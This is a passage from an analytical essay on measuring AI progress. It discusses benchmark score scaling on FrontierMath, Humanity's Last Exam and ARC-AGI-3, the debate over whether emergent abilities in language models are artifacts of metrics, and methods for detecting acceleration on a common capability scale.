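**ARC-AGI-3.** Log-odds make sense for a share of problems solved, but an ARC-AGI-3 score isn't one, because it depends on the square of the model's efficiency. If Opus 5 and Astra had both finished every level, their scores would mean that Opus 5 took about 1.8 times as many actions as the human player and Astra about 1.3 times as many. Taking the square root of each score roughly undoes the squaring and gives scores of 7%, 55% and 79%, with monthly gains of 0.69 and 0.84. The steady pace in the table therefore comes partly from the scoring formula, and another equally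 sensible formula would show a slight speed-up.

The choice of harness matters much more than this. Astra's 99.9% is 6.9 in log-odds, 6.4 above its score on the Standard harness the same day. Tier 4's record took fourteen months to rise that much.

**Humanity's Last Exam.** Errors in the answer key explain part of the slowdown. If the highest reachable text-only score is between 74% and 79%, as Zhai and colleagues' corrections imply, then 61.4% is much closer to the top than it looks. With that ceiling, the monthly gains become about 0.18 before November 2025 and 0.12 to 0.14 afterwards. Some slowing remains, but the tests may have used different settings, and the series has only three points.

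### What experts expected

Humanity's Last Exam forecast that models might exceed 50% by the end of 2025, which was slightly too optimistic judging by Gemini 3 Pro's score of 40%. The same model scored 48% on the corrected answer key, so errors in the exam may account for most of the shortfall.

People underestimated progress on FrontierMath by much more. Yang-Hui He, a mathematician who wrote problems for Tier 4, describes the launch of the first tiers in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), the published version of a September 2026 lecture. He recalls a feeling that the benchmark would be safe for years and that machines would not get above 5%. Within months they were at 10% to 25%. This is one participant's later recollection, but other statements from the time fit it. Epoch AI's description of Tier 4, which Zheng and colleagues quote, allowed that some problems might remain "unsolved by AI for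 decades". Fourteen months after launch, Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems in the corrected set.

The expectation that scores would stay below 5% shows how misleading scores near the floor can be. Going from 2% to 5% is a gain of less than one unit of log-odds, which would take about three months at the pace models later sustained on Tier 4.

Forecasters who had seen a few results did better. In October 2025, when the Tier 4 record was 13%, traders on Manifold gave a 50% chance that the best score at the end of the year would be between 10% and 20%, and a 28% chance that it would be between 20% and 30%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% the following month. But the forecast covered less than three months, and it didn't require anyone to guess when scores would start rising steeply.

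### Was it a phase transition?

Yang-Hui He says mathematicians generally feel that AI's reasoning ability went through a "phase transition" in the eight or nine months before his lecture, and he calls FrontierMath the best thermometer of it. In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change of state under gradually changing conditions, as when steadily heated water reaches its boiling point and turns to steam.

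This is a reasonable description of the Tier 4 score, since the record rose from 19% in November 2025 to 97.6% ten months later. As a claim about ability, it implies that the pace of improvement changed around the turn of the year, and the Tier 4 results show no such change. After adjustment, log-odds grew by 0.34 a month before November 2025 and by 0.32 a month from then until May 2026. If the pace did change, it changed in the summer, and the only evidence for that is a couple of problems at the top of the scale.

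The other records give his case little support. ARC-AGI-3 didn't exist before March 2026, so it has no earlier pace to compare with. Progress on Humanity's Last Exam slowed over that period. On Tiers 1 to 3, the fastest progress came much earlier, between November 2024 and April 2025, soon after developers started releasing models trained to reason at length. That may have been a real break, though Epoch AI also changed its test software between the early and later evaluations.

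Yang-Hui He also attributes the transition to better ways of training models, such as rewarding them for answers that a program can verify, and to changes in how people use models. These changes include having several agents check each other's work, giving models access to outside programs, and using more computation per question. In the co-mathematician, changes of this second kind raised the same underlying model's score from 19% to 48%. That gain is progress in what AI systems can do for mathematicians, but it isn't evidence that the models themselves suddenly improved.

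His strongest evidence comes from outside the benchmark. Between May and September 2026, AI systems produced a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős made about 80 years earlier, along with several other results on well-known open problems. These results are hard to explain as artifacts of scoring, but a count of famous problems solved also has a floor, since it stays at zero until a system can solve one.

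Yang-Hui He goes further and says that AI can now solve a typical well-defined research problem in any branch of mathematics 90% of the time. Tier 4 results can't support this claim, because the problem writers already knew the answers and models didn't have to prove anything. Epoch AI's newer collection of unsolved problems is a closer test of research. By autumn 2026, AI systems working alone had solved five of the 49, and mathematicians working with AI had solved another five.

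## The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) used the term "phase transition" in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, before Yang-Hui He applied it to AI progress. They used it for abilities that smaller language models lack and larger ones have. They called these abilities emergent and said they could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. A year later, three Stanford researchers replied that many of the jumps came from the way people scored the tests. The question is still open, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of the jumps as contested.

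Graphs of emergent abilities have the same flat stretch and steep rise as graphs of record scores on hard benchmarks. Researchers have studied emergent abilities for longer and with better controls, since anyone with enough computing power can train a series of models that differ only in size.

### What Wei and colleagues claimed

Wei and colleagues collected published results and plotted test scores against training computation, counted in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). For an emergent ability, the score stays at random guessing up to some amount of computation and then rises well above it.

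Their first example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, in which the model sees two solved problems before the one it has to answer. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs (13 billion parameters). Scores for Google's LaMDA models stayed near zero until about 10^23 FLOPs (68 billion parameters). In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) quote another team's figures for three-digit addition: 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion.

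Other tasks had other thresholds. On MMLU, the test of general academic knowledge, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did clearly better. On Word in Context, which asks whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, GPT-3 failed even at its largest size. Its developers suspected that the architecture was to blame, but Google later beat chance with PaLM, a model of the same general design with 540 billion parameters. Some techniques had thresholds too, such as asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step, which beat ordinary prompting only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more.

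Wei and colleagues didn't think these thresholds were fixed. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collaborative benchmark of over 200 tasks, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion performed near chance, but PaLM with 62 billion performed above chance. The researchers suggested that better training data and differences in architecture might explain this.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" already addressed the main objection to its claims, that exact-match scoring might "disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". On six BIG-Bench tasks, small models with flat scores were already improving in cross-entropy loss, which is lower the more probability a model gives to the correct text. But the paper treats this explanation as incomplete, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where the model only picks an option and there are no partly correct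 answers to credit.

### How exact-match scoring produces a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that objection into a formula. Suppose a correct answer is L tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if every token is right. If the errors are independent, the probability of that is p multiplied by itself L times:

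score ≈ p^L

On a five-token answer, such as a five-digit sum written one digit per token, a model that gets each digit right with probability p = 0.5 scores 0.5^5, or about 3%, and one with p = 0.9 scores 0.9^5, or about 59%. The score rises nineteenfold while digit accuracy less than doubles. For an answer of L tokens, the slope of p^L is L·p^(L−1), so in this example an extra percentage point of digit accuracy adds about 0.3 points to the score at p = 0.5 and about 3.3 at p = 0.9.

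To connect this with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls as a power law, (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is negative. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of p, p equals exp(−(N/c)^α) and the score is about exp(−L(N/c)^α). Hu and colleagues fitted a formula of the same form to their small models' success rates.

Suppose that p is 50% for a model with 1 billion parameters and that the loss shrinks by a factor of about 2.6 with every tenfold increase in size.

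| Parameters | Chance that a digit is right | Exact-match score, five digits | Wrong digits per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 17% | 0.014% | 4.2 |
| 1 billion | 50% | 3.1% | 2.5 |
| 10 billion | 76% | 26% | 1.2 |
| 100 billion | 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The exact-match scores look like an emergent ability because they stay near zero over a tenfold increase in model size and then climb steeply. The values in the last column are calculated from the same answers, but they fall steadily.

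The assumption of independent errors is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that forgets to carry a digit may get several digits wrong at once, so its exact-match score will usually be higher than p^L. They use the formula only to show that a smooth improvement can produce this shape.

The formula doesn't cover multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single token. On those tests the jump comes from a different scoring rule, which gives full credit if the correct option has the highest probability and no credit otherwise. If a larger model raises the probability of the correct option from 20% to 30% while the most likely wrong option stays at 28%, the score on that question goes from 0 to 1.

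### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on the GPT-3 family, the only models with well-known emergent abilities that outsiders could query. They gave four models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. Under exact-match scoring, accuracy jumped sharply with model size when the answer had four or five digits. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, which counts the tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer. The jump disappeared, and scores improved steadily with size.

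They also wrote many more test problems. On the larger test, every model in the family scored above chance even under exact-match scoring, and the score fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

In their second test, Schaeffer and colleagues surveyed BIG-Bench, for which they had only the published scores of most models. They reasoned that if emergent abilities belonged to the models, jumps should appear under any reasonable metric. But at most five of BIG-Bench's 39 metrics showed any. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had annotated by hand, more than 92% appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and the multiple-choice rule. BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, so this concentration is less likely to reflect only how often those two metrics are used. Finally, they rescored tasks on which LaMDA had jumped under the multiple-choice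 rule, this time with the Brier score, which takes into account the probabilities a model gives to the options. These jumps disappeared too.

In the third test in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a cutoff, the same networks seemed, for some cutoffs, to acquire the ability suddenly. They got a similar result by requiring an image classifier to label several handwritten characters correctly in a row.

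The vision experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that one created any particular jump in a language model. The arithmetic test comes closer to showing this, because the models' answers stayed the same and only the scoring changed. However, it covers only two tasks and one family of models.

Schaeffer's public statements went further than the paper. He told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper's limitations section warns readers not to conclude that language models can't have emergent abilities, and claims only that some reported ones appear to be mirages.

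### Too few items, or a curved scale

The mirage argument combines two claims that people often confuse, one of which is about a floor effect. In the table above, the 1-billion-parameter model solves 3.1% of the sums, so it would score zero on a 50-item test about a fifth of the time. The smallest model would need about 7,000 sums to get one right on average. Its ability would seem absent on an ordinary test but would show up on a long enough one, just as repeated attempts reveal success rates that a single run misses.

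The other claim is about the shape of the metric. Even with unlimited test items, the scores in the table would go from 0.014% to 3%, 26% and 59%, and a graph of them would look steep unless the metric changed. So the longer arithmetic test is evidence against the claim that smaller models lack the ability, and the switch to edit distance is evidence that the underlying change isn't sharp.

Berti and colleagues object that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the results of their longer test on a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes the curves look smoother than a linear one would. Accuracy on some problems still rises from under 10% to nearly 100% between the last two model sizes. The objection is fair about the shape of the curves, but it doesn't affect the finding that the smaller models scored above chance.

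Testing too few model sizes can also create an apparent jump. The four GPT-3 models include nothing between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap, so any improvement between those sizes looks like a single step. In three-digit addition, for example, the rise from 1% to 8% took little more than one doubling in size, at about 1.9 log-odds per doubling. The apparent leap from 8% to 80% took a thirteenfold increase in size, or 3.8 doublings, at about 1.0 log-odds per doubling. On this scale the models improved faster before the apparent leap than during it, although an error of one percentage point in the 1% score would change the comparison a lot.

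A test's format can also cause floor effects. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) compares two ways of testing analogies at successive stages of one 7-billion-parameter model's training. The model did well earlier in training when it only had to choose between answers than when it had to write the answer itself. A similar effect could explain why some small models fail tests of things they partly know.

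### Whether whole answers are what counts

The most common reply to the mirage argument is that partial credit measures the wrong thing. Hu and colleagues made this point about computer programs, which either work or don't. Berti and colleagues make it about arithmetic. If a model adds 4,237 and 5,487 and answers 2,724 instead of 9,724, its edit distance is one token, but it is wrong by 7,000. Schaeffer and colleagues partly agree, writing that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences.

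If a tool is useful only when its whole answer is right, its usefulness really can jump while p, its accuracy on each part of the answer, rises steadily. Wei and colleagues also claimed that nobody could predict emergent abilities from smaller models, but someone who measures p may be able to predict the jump quite well. A developer who knew that digit accuracy was 76% and rising along a known curve could estimate when the model would add five-digit numbers reliably. This works best when the parts of an answer can be checked separately.

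Wei and colleagues also found sharp rises on four tasks, including translation from French to English, under metrics that reward partly correct answers. Berti and colleagues count these as evidence against the mirage argument. For translation, however, the metric is BLEU, which compares short runs of words in the model's output with a reference translation. Schaeffer and colleagues show that BLEU is sharply nonlinear despite giving partial credit. It multiplies the match rates for runs of one, two, three and four words, so if no four-word run matches, the score is zero. The three-word sentence "hello there general" gets zero even when it matches the reference perfectly, because it contains no run of four words.

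Berti and colleagues also think the BIG-Bench survey sets its threshold for emergence too high. The survey divides the gap between the best and worst results by the typical step between neighbouring model sizes and, according to Berti and colleagues, counts a task as emergent only if this ratio is above 100. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have a ratio of just 8.5, though most people would call that a jump. The hand-annotated list doesn't depend on this threshold, and it supports the same conclusion.

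### Thresholds in the training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, offer the best evidence that some thresholds are not artifacts of the metric. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on twelve datasets. They plotted the scores against pre-training loss instead of model size. Pre-training loss measures how well a model predicts its training text.

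Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise.

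Du and colleagues then checked the two exams with continuous metrics. The average probability that the model gave to the correct option stayed flat down to the same threshold and then rose. The Brier score began to improve earlier, as the mirage argument predicts, but they explain why it can do so without the model getting better at the task.

The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. Lower is better. Suppose each of four options is correct equally often. A model that always puts 100% on option A scores 0 on the quarter of questions where A is correct and 2 on the others, so it averages 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25², or 0.75. Neither model uses the question, yet the second has half the Brier score. A smooth fall from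 1.5 to 0.75 shows only that a model has stopped being confident without reason, so progress on the task itself begins below 0.75.

This criticism applies to the LaMDA result. Du and colleagues suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options, since some of the plotted values would otherwise be too low. If so, guessing would score 0.25 on two of the four tasks, 0.1875 on the third and 0.16 on the fourth, and only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing. The curves would be smooth, but most of each curve would be worse than chance. The general point about the Brier score doesn't depend on this guess about how the plots were made.

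The choice of which probability to track also matters. Du and colleagues point out that as a model learns to write fluent text, it can assign higher probability to both the correct and incorrect options without getting better at telling them apart. The same problem limits the probability measure that Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues studied.

Du and colleagues found that performance stays flat until the loss falls below 2.2, then "gradually climbs". This contradicts the claim that smooth metrics always show improvement from the smallest model upwards, and it means that anyone extrapolating from models with a loss above that threshold would have predicted no progress. But the finding doesn't show that ability appears all at once.

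Du and colleagues applied the continuous metrics only to the two exams and not to the school mathematics problems, so exact-match scoring could still explain some of the flat stretch there. The value of 2.2 holds only for their text and their way of dividing it into tokens. Loss also isn't always a good guide to ability. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well but performed very differently on downstream tasks after a shift in the data.

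### Sudden changes inside a network

A second line of evidence comes from measuring single models as they train instead of comparing models of different sizes. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a set of small public models with copies saved throughout training. They used five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten models of each size that differed only in their random starting values.

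In one task the model sees a sequence of numbers, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to continue it. The probability it gives to the correct number stays very low for much of training, then jumps from one saved copy of the model to the next. Late in training the copies are 1,000 steps apart, so the jump takes less than 1% of the 143,000-step run. Since this is a probability and not a pass-or-fail score, the multiple-choice rule can't have caused the jump.

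The jump coincides with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that select which earlier words a model uses for its next prediction. The relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly until the jump, after which some attend to the previous number and others to the place where the sequence appeared before. To test whether these patterns caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues copied them from the model just after the jump into the version just before it. Doing this for the 16 most influential heads restored most of the missing performance. They also trained small networks on an artificial task with a known correct attention pattern. The error normally stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly, but when they nudged the attention towards the correct pattern, the networks learned smoothly and almost at once.

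These results are good evidence that a network can acquire a skill abruptly, though the models are tiny by current standards and the tasks are simple forms of copying and pattern-matching. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result, in which several continuous measures of a model's output changed at the same moment.

An abrupt change can be predictable, although Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence combines suddenness with unpredictability. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) concerns induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. They appear suddenly, but the number of training updates before they appear follows a simple formula, e^α · B^β · C^γ, where B is the number of text samples in each update and C is the length of each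 sample. The fitted values of β and γ are about −0.47 and −0.59, so doubling the number of samples reduces the number of updates by about 28%, and doubling the length of each sample reduces it by about a third.

### Many runs, many models

Baherwani and colleagues also found that the timing of a jump depended partly on chance. Some of the smallest models never learned to repeat the sequence, while all ten models at both 160 million and 410 million parameters did. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

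Zhao and colleagues, whose 2026 study Berti and colleagues describe, explained emergence by variation among networks of the same size. They trained 200 to 250 small networks of each size on artificial tasks such as counting. Near the size where the ability appeared, the networks split into those that succeeded and those that failed, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose smoothly with size. They found the same split in language models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, even with a continuous measure of error.

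Suppose the chance that a training run succeeds rises gradually across five model sizes: 5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and then 95%. A company that trains one model of each size gets a single success or failure at each. About 72% of the time, its graph will show failures up to some size and successes from then on, which looks like a clean jump. The jump is real for those models, but it might appear at a different size in a second set of training runs.

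Sun and Wang (2025), also covered in Berti and colleagues' survey, analysed 1,186 public models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. They found no sharp transition with size on any of the twelve, though some curves bent or fell. This is compatible with the abrupt changes found in studies of single networks, because an average over thousands of models that each acquire a skill at a different point would be smooth even if every one acquired it abruptly. The public models also differ in data and training methods, which would blur any threshold further.

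Whether a jump appears depends partly on what researchers average over. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that combining easy and hard test items in one score can create a threshold that neither group shows alone. It suggests checking whether a jump persists across different metrics, item groups and prompts, and whether something inside the model explains it. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, whom Berti and colleagues follow, give most weight to the last check. They hold that no score curve can establish emergence without evidence that the network has reorganised internally. This definition is stricter than Wei and colleagues', and most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list have not been tested against it.

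### Training for the test

Graphs of emergent abilities often combine models from different developers and years. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) argues that this introduces a confound called training on the test task. The term covers any use of knowledge about the kind of task in the test during training, such as adding many multiple-choice questions or school mathematics problems to the training text. It differs from cheating, in which the training text includes the actual test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider training on the test task malpractice, and developers do it more and more.

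To adjust for differences in how much models had practiced for the test, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained each model briefly on the same task-relevant data before testing it. On MMLU, newer models had seemed to outperform older ones trained with the same amount of computation, and high accuracy had seemed emergent. After the adjustment, old and new models followed the same curve, and accuracy began to rise at a much smaller model size. They report that emergence largely vanished, including in cases that the choice of metric couldn't explain.

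Some flat stretches in performance may reflect unfamiliarity with the task format rather than a lack of knowledge or reasoning. A small model may have learned which chemical elements are gases at room temperature but still fail a multiple-choice question about them because it can't handle the four lettered options. On this view, larger models seem to jump in capability partly because they can work out the format without help.

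Testing a model after brief training measures something different, however. A model that succeeds only after training didn't have the ability in the sense that matters to someone who uses it without that training, and the training may teach part of the task. Wei and colleagues would probably not regard such success as a refutation, since they noted that better data and training could give smaller models an ability.

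The confound can't explain Du and colleagues' threshold, because they trained all their models on the same text. The two results are still compatible. If none of the models had much practice at exams, all of them might need to reach a certain level of general ability before they could make any progress on the questions, and targeted practice might lower that level.

### Reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have released models with a second stage of training that rewards them for correct answers to problems a program can check. These models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Berti and colleagues treat the models' skills as a new kind of emergent ability. But the gains come from a change in training and more computation per answer, not from model size, so they fall outside Wei and colleagues' definition unless someone compares models of several sizes with the same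 training.

An early result suggested that changes in training can greatly shift the model size at which an ability appears. Wei and colleagues list GPT-3 as needing 175 billion parameters to add four- and five-digit numbers. When another team trained models to write out the intermediate steps of eight-digit sums, this began to help at 40 million parameters.

Written reasoning also weakens the p^L argument. The formula assumes that one wrong token ruins the answer, but a reasoning model can detect a mistake, go back and try another method. Its success rate therefore depends on how often it catches errors as well as how often it makes them. A small improvement in catching errors could raise scores on long problems considerably. That would be a real change in what the model can do, even if the underlying improvement was gradual.

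High scores alone don't show whether such a change was sudden, because a single model's score can't show how ability varies with size. Berti and colleagues list some impressive scores, such as 87.7% for OpenAI's o3 on a set of graduate-level science questions, and suggest that these may call older findings into question, including evidence that emergent abilities depended on showing models worked examples. The controlled experiments on loss thresholds, random starting values and attention patterns all used models of at most 32 billion parameters, without the second stage of training. The extra gain of about 0.40 log-odds that Meng and colleagues found on hard programming problems is more relevant, but it is a modest break from the earlier pattern and comes from a comparison over time.

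### Emergent abilities and jumps on hard benchmarks

Scores on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-3 resemble those in Wei and colleagues' graphs. In both, scores stay near the floor and then rise steeply under a scoring rule that gives little or no credit for partial success. However, findings from the emergence dispute apply only partly to hard benchmarks, because the two kinds of graph differ in their horizontal axis, in how people chose the test items, and in how much training changed from one model to the next.

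The p^L argument applies best to long tasks with all-or-nothing marking. If errors can't be repaired, a model that improves from 50% to 90% accuracy on each step of a ten-step problem goes from solving it about once in a thousand attempts to solving it 35% of the time. FrontierMath problems may well work like this, but nobody can check it the way Schaeffer and colleagues checked arithmetic, because the test records only the final answer. Partial credit for correct digits would be meaningless, since getting most of the digits right doesn't mean the derivation was closer to correct. The formula applies less to Humanity's Last Exam, where many answers are a single fact or a short phrase. ARC-AGI-3 uses a different nonlinear rule, which squares the model's efficiency.

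The floor-effect part of the mirage argument applies directly to FrontierMath's Tier 4, which had too few problems at launch to distinguish a weak model from one with no ability. Schaeffer and colleagues could simply generate more arithmetic problems, but nobody can do that with research-level problems. Humanity's Last Exam always had enough questions, and its launch scores were low mainly because of its difficulty filter.

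Most of the tasks in Wei and colleagues' graphs weren't selected because models failed them, so a flat stretch there usually reflects how hard the task is for small models. TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, is an exception. Its questions were chosen because GPT-3 models got them wrong, and as a result GPT-3 stayed at chance at every size. DeepMind's Gopher models, which played no part in the selection, jumped to more than 20% above chance at the largest size. Size surely mattered, because the smaller Gopher models also failed, but choosing questions that GPT-3 got wrong would produce this kind of contrast between the two families. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same effect is built into every comparison between the launch models and later ones.

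The numerical value of Du and colleagues' loss threshold can't be applied to the models on a hard benchmark's chart. The threshold is based on comparisons between models trained on the same text, while the models on the chart come from rival companies with different data, and many have had a second stage of training that the pre-training loss doesn't reflect. Their result is still a warning against concluding from the mirage argument that a model with a score of zero was improving all along. On some tests it wasn't, at least on the measures that Du and colleagues tried, and a zero on FrontierMath in 2024 might also have meant no ability at all.

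The Pythia experiments show that a network can acquire a single skill abruptly during training. A benchmark score averages many items, so abrupt gains in many different skills would tend to produce a smooth curve. The score would jump only if a large share of the items depended on the same skill. The Pythia results don't show that this happened on any of the three hard benchmarks.

Wei and colleagues asked what happens when a developer makes the same kind of model larger. On a chart of record scores for a hard benchmark, model size changes along with much else, and it may not be the most important change. Du and colleagues note that Meta's LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3, a model thirteen times its size, on MMLU, thanks to more training text and better filtering. So even if scores rise smoothly with size, there could still be a real jump over time, because a company can change its training method suddenly.

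Training on the test task matters more for hard benchmarks than it did for the original dispute. Once a benchmark becomes prominent, developers know what kind of task it contains and can train for it without seeing its questions. Models released after FrontierMath have had much more practice with hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Some of that practice probably improves their general mathematical ability, but some may only make them better at this kind of test. Separating the two effects would require the adjustment that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used, which is to train old and new models on the same extra problems before testing them again. Outside researchers can do this with models whose weights are public, but not with most record-setting models.

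## Testing for a real acceleration on a common scale

A steep rise on one hard benchmark can come from faster progress or from the way the benchmark is built. Researchers can't tell which from that benchmark's scores alone, but they sometimes can from several benchmarks together. While FrontierMath was at its floor, models were still making measurable gains on easier tests. A common-scale index uses those gains by fitting many benchmarks together to place models and benchmarks on one numerical scale. Researchers can then look for a change of pace in estimated ability instead of in percentages.

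### Joining overlapping benchmarks

Suppose four models, each better than the last, take two benchmarks. Both benchmarks follow the logistic curve with a slope of 1.

| Model | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 98% | 50% |
| 4 | not tested | 88% |

Model 2 has log-odds of 2 on A and −2 on B, so B is four units harder than A. Model 4 is two units above B's difficulty and therefore six units above A's, although it never took A. Model 2 is the best link between the benchmarks because its scores are far from both the ceiling on A and the floor on B. Model 1's 2% on B and Model 3's 98% on A are weaker links, since a few lucky or unlucky answers could change their log-odds a lot.

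Researchers don't know the slopes in advance, so they also have to estimate them from models that took both tests. Models 1 and 2 are two units apart on A, and their log-odds on B also differ by about two, so B is about as steep as A. If their log-odds on B had differed by four, B would be twice as steep.

### How Ho and colleagues fitted the scale

Ho and colleagues applied this idea to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The average model had scores on only about seven of the benchmarks. They left out any model with scores on three or fewer, because it would do little to connect the benchmarks to each other. Some of the scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which used a consistent set-up. The rest came from outside sources, where the harness often differed from one model to the next.

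Their program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. It estimates 253 numbers, about one for every five scores. It doesn't use release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

The scores alone don't fix the scale. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, the old commonsense test, to 0 and its slope to 1. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Using a different benchmark as the anchor changed the estimates very little.

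The fitted curves predict scores fairly well, accounting for 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But when Ho and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the fit was just as good. Their data therefore can't show whether log-odds or plain percentages are the better measure in the middle of the range.

### Why a benchmark at its floor adds little

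A benchmark on which every model scores near zero has almost no influence on this fit. If the program predicts 0.1% and a model scores 2%, the squared gap is about 0.0004. A ten-point miss on a mid-range benchmark gives a squared gap of 0.01, nearly 30 times as large. The program can therefore place the hard benchmark at almost any difficulty above the models' abilities without making the overall fit much worse.

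Even an exact score of 2% would not determine the benchmark's difficulty, because it fixes only the product of the slope and the distance between model and benchmark. The benchmark is about one unit above the model if the slope is 4, and 3.9 units above if the slope is 1. If models improve by 0.55 units a year, they would reach a score of 50% in less than two years with a slope of 4 and in about seven years with a slope of 1.

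The errors also tend to be overestimates of difficulty. When a model scores exactly zero, raising the benchmark's difficulty always brings the prediction a little closer to the actual score, and only the penalty on extreme values limits the estimate. This is probably why Ho and colleagues expect their fit to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Once a few models score between 20% and 80%, their scores constrain the estimate much better, and it can fall sharply.

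### The acceleration test

Ho and colleagues first used simulated data to test whether their scale could reveal a speed-up in progress. They simulated models whose ability rose at a steady rate until a chosen date and then two, four or eight times as fast, while the difficulty of new benchmarks kept rising at the old rate. In one typical set-up, 600 models and 30 benchmarks appeared over ten years, and each model took a random quarter of the benchmarks. Using only the scores, the program fitted the common scale, picked out the models that had set records, and drew two straight lines that met at whatever date fitted best. The test counted an acceleration if the ratio of the second line's slope to the first's exceeded a set threshold.

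Under moderate noise, the test detected a doubling of pace within two to three months when all models sped up. Larger accelerations were hardly easier to detect. Noise affected detection time far more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half the moderate level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did.

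The test also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period. If a real doubling occurred in 20 of 100 periods and the test found all of them, it would also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80 at the average rate, so only 40% of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, not to prove them.

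The simulations also avoided floor effects, because Ho and colleagues kept only scores between 5% and 95%, so every simulated result was informative. A real record-setting model often scores near 100% on older tests and near zero on the newest, so fewer of its scores are informative and two to three months is probably optimistic.

On the real data, the best fit put the change in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is a 1.95-fold increase, just under the test's threshold of 2, so it did not qualify as an acceleration. The near miss shouldn't count for much either way, given the test's false-alarm rate. When Ho and colleagues added the sparser data from before 2023, the best fit was an increase of about 1.7-fold in mid-2024.

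April 2024 is also five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The method may explain part of that gap, because it fits two lines that have to meet. These lines can't represent a sudden jump in level, so a jump in September could make the fitted line bend earlier. In their post about the paper, Ho and colleagues add that real accelerations may be more gradual than the one their test assumes, and would need methods designed for gradual change.

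### A second test, by prediction

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a method that guards better against false alarms. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to some point, checked how well each predicted the following six months, then added the next result and repeated the process. The curves ranged from a single straight line to one that goes to infinity at a finite date. A flexible curve that merely follows past noise should predict badly.

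They applied this to four measures of ability. On three of them, the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the rest. Those three were the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is Epoch AI's regularly updated version of Ho and colleagues' scale; METR's time horizon; and an index built from mathematics problems. On these measures, reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the researchers couldn't pin down a growth rate. The result held when they filled in the days between releases, which ruled out the possibility that a faster release schedule only looked like faster progress.

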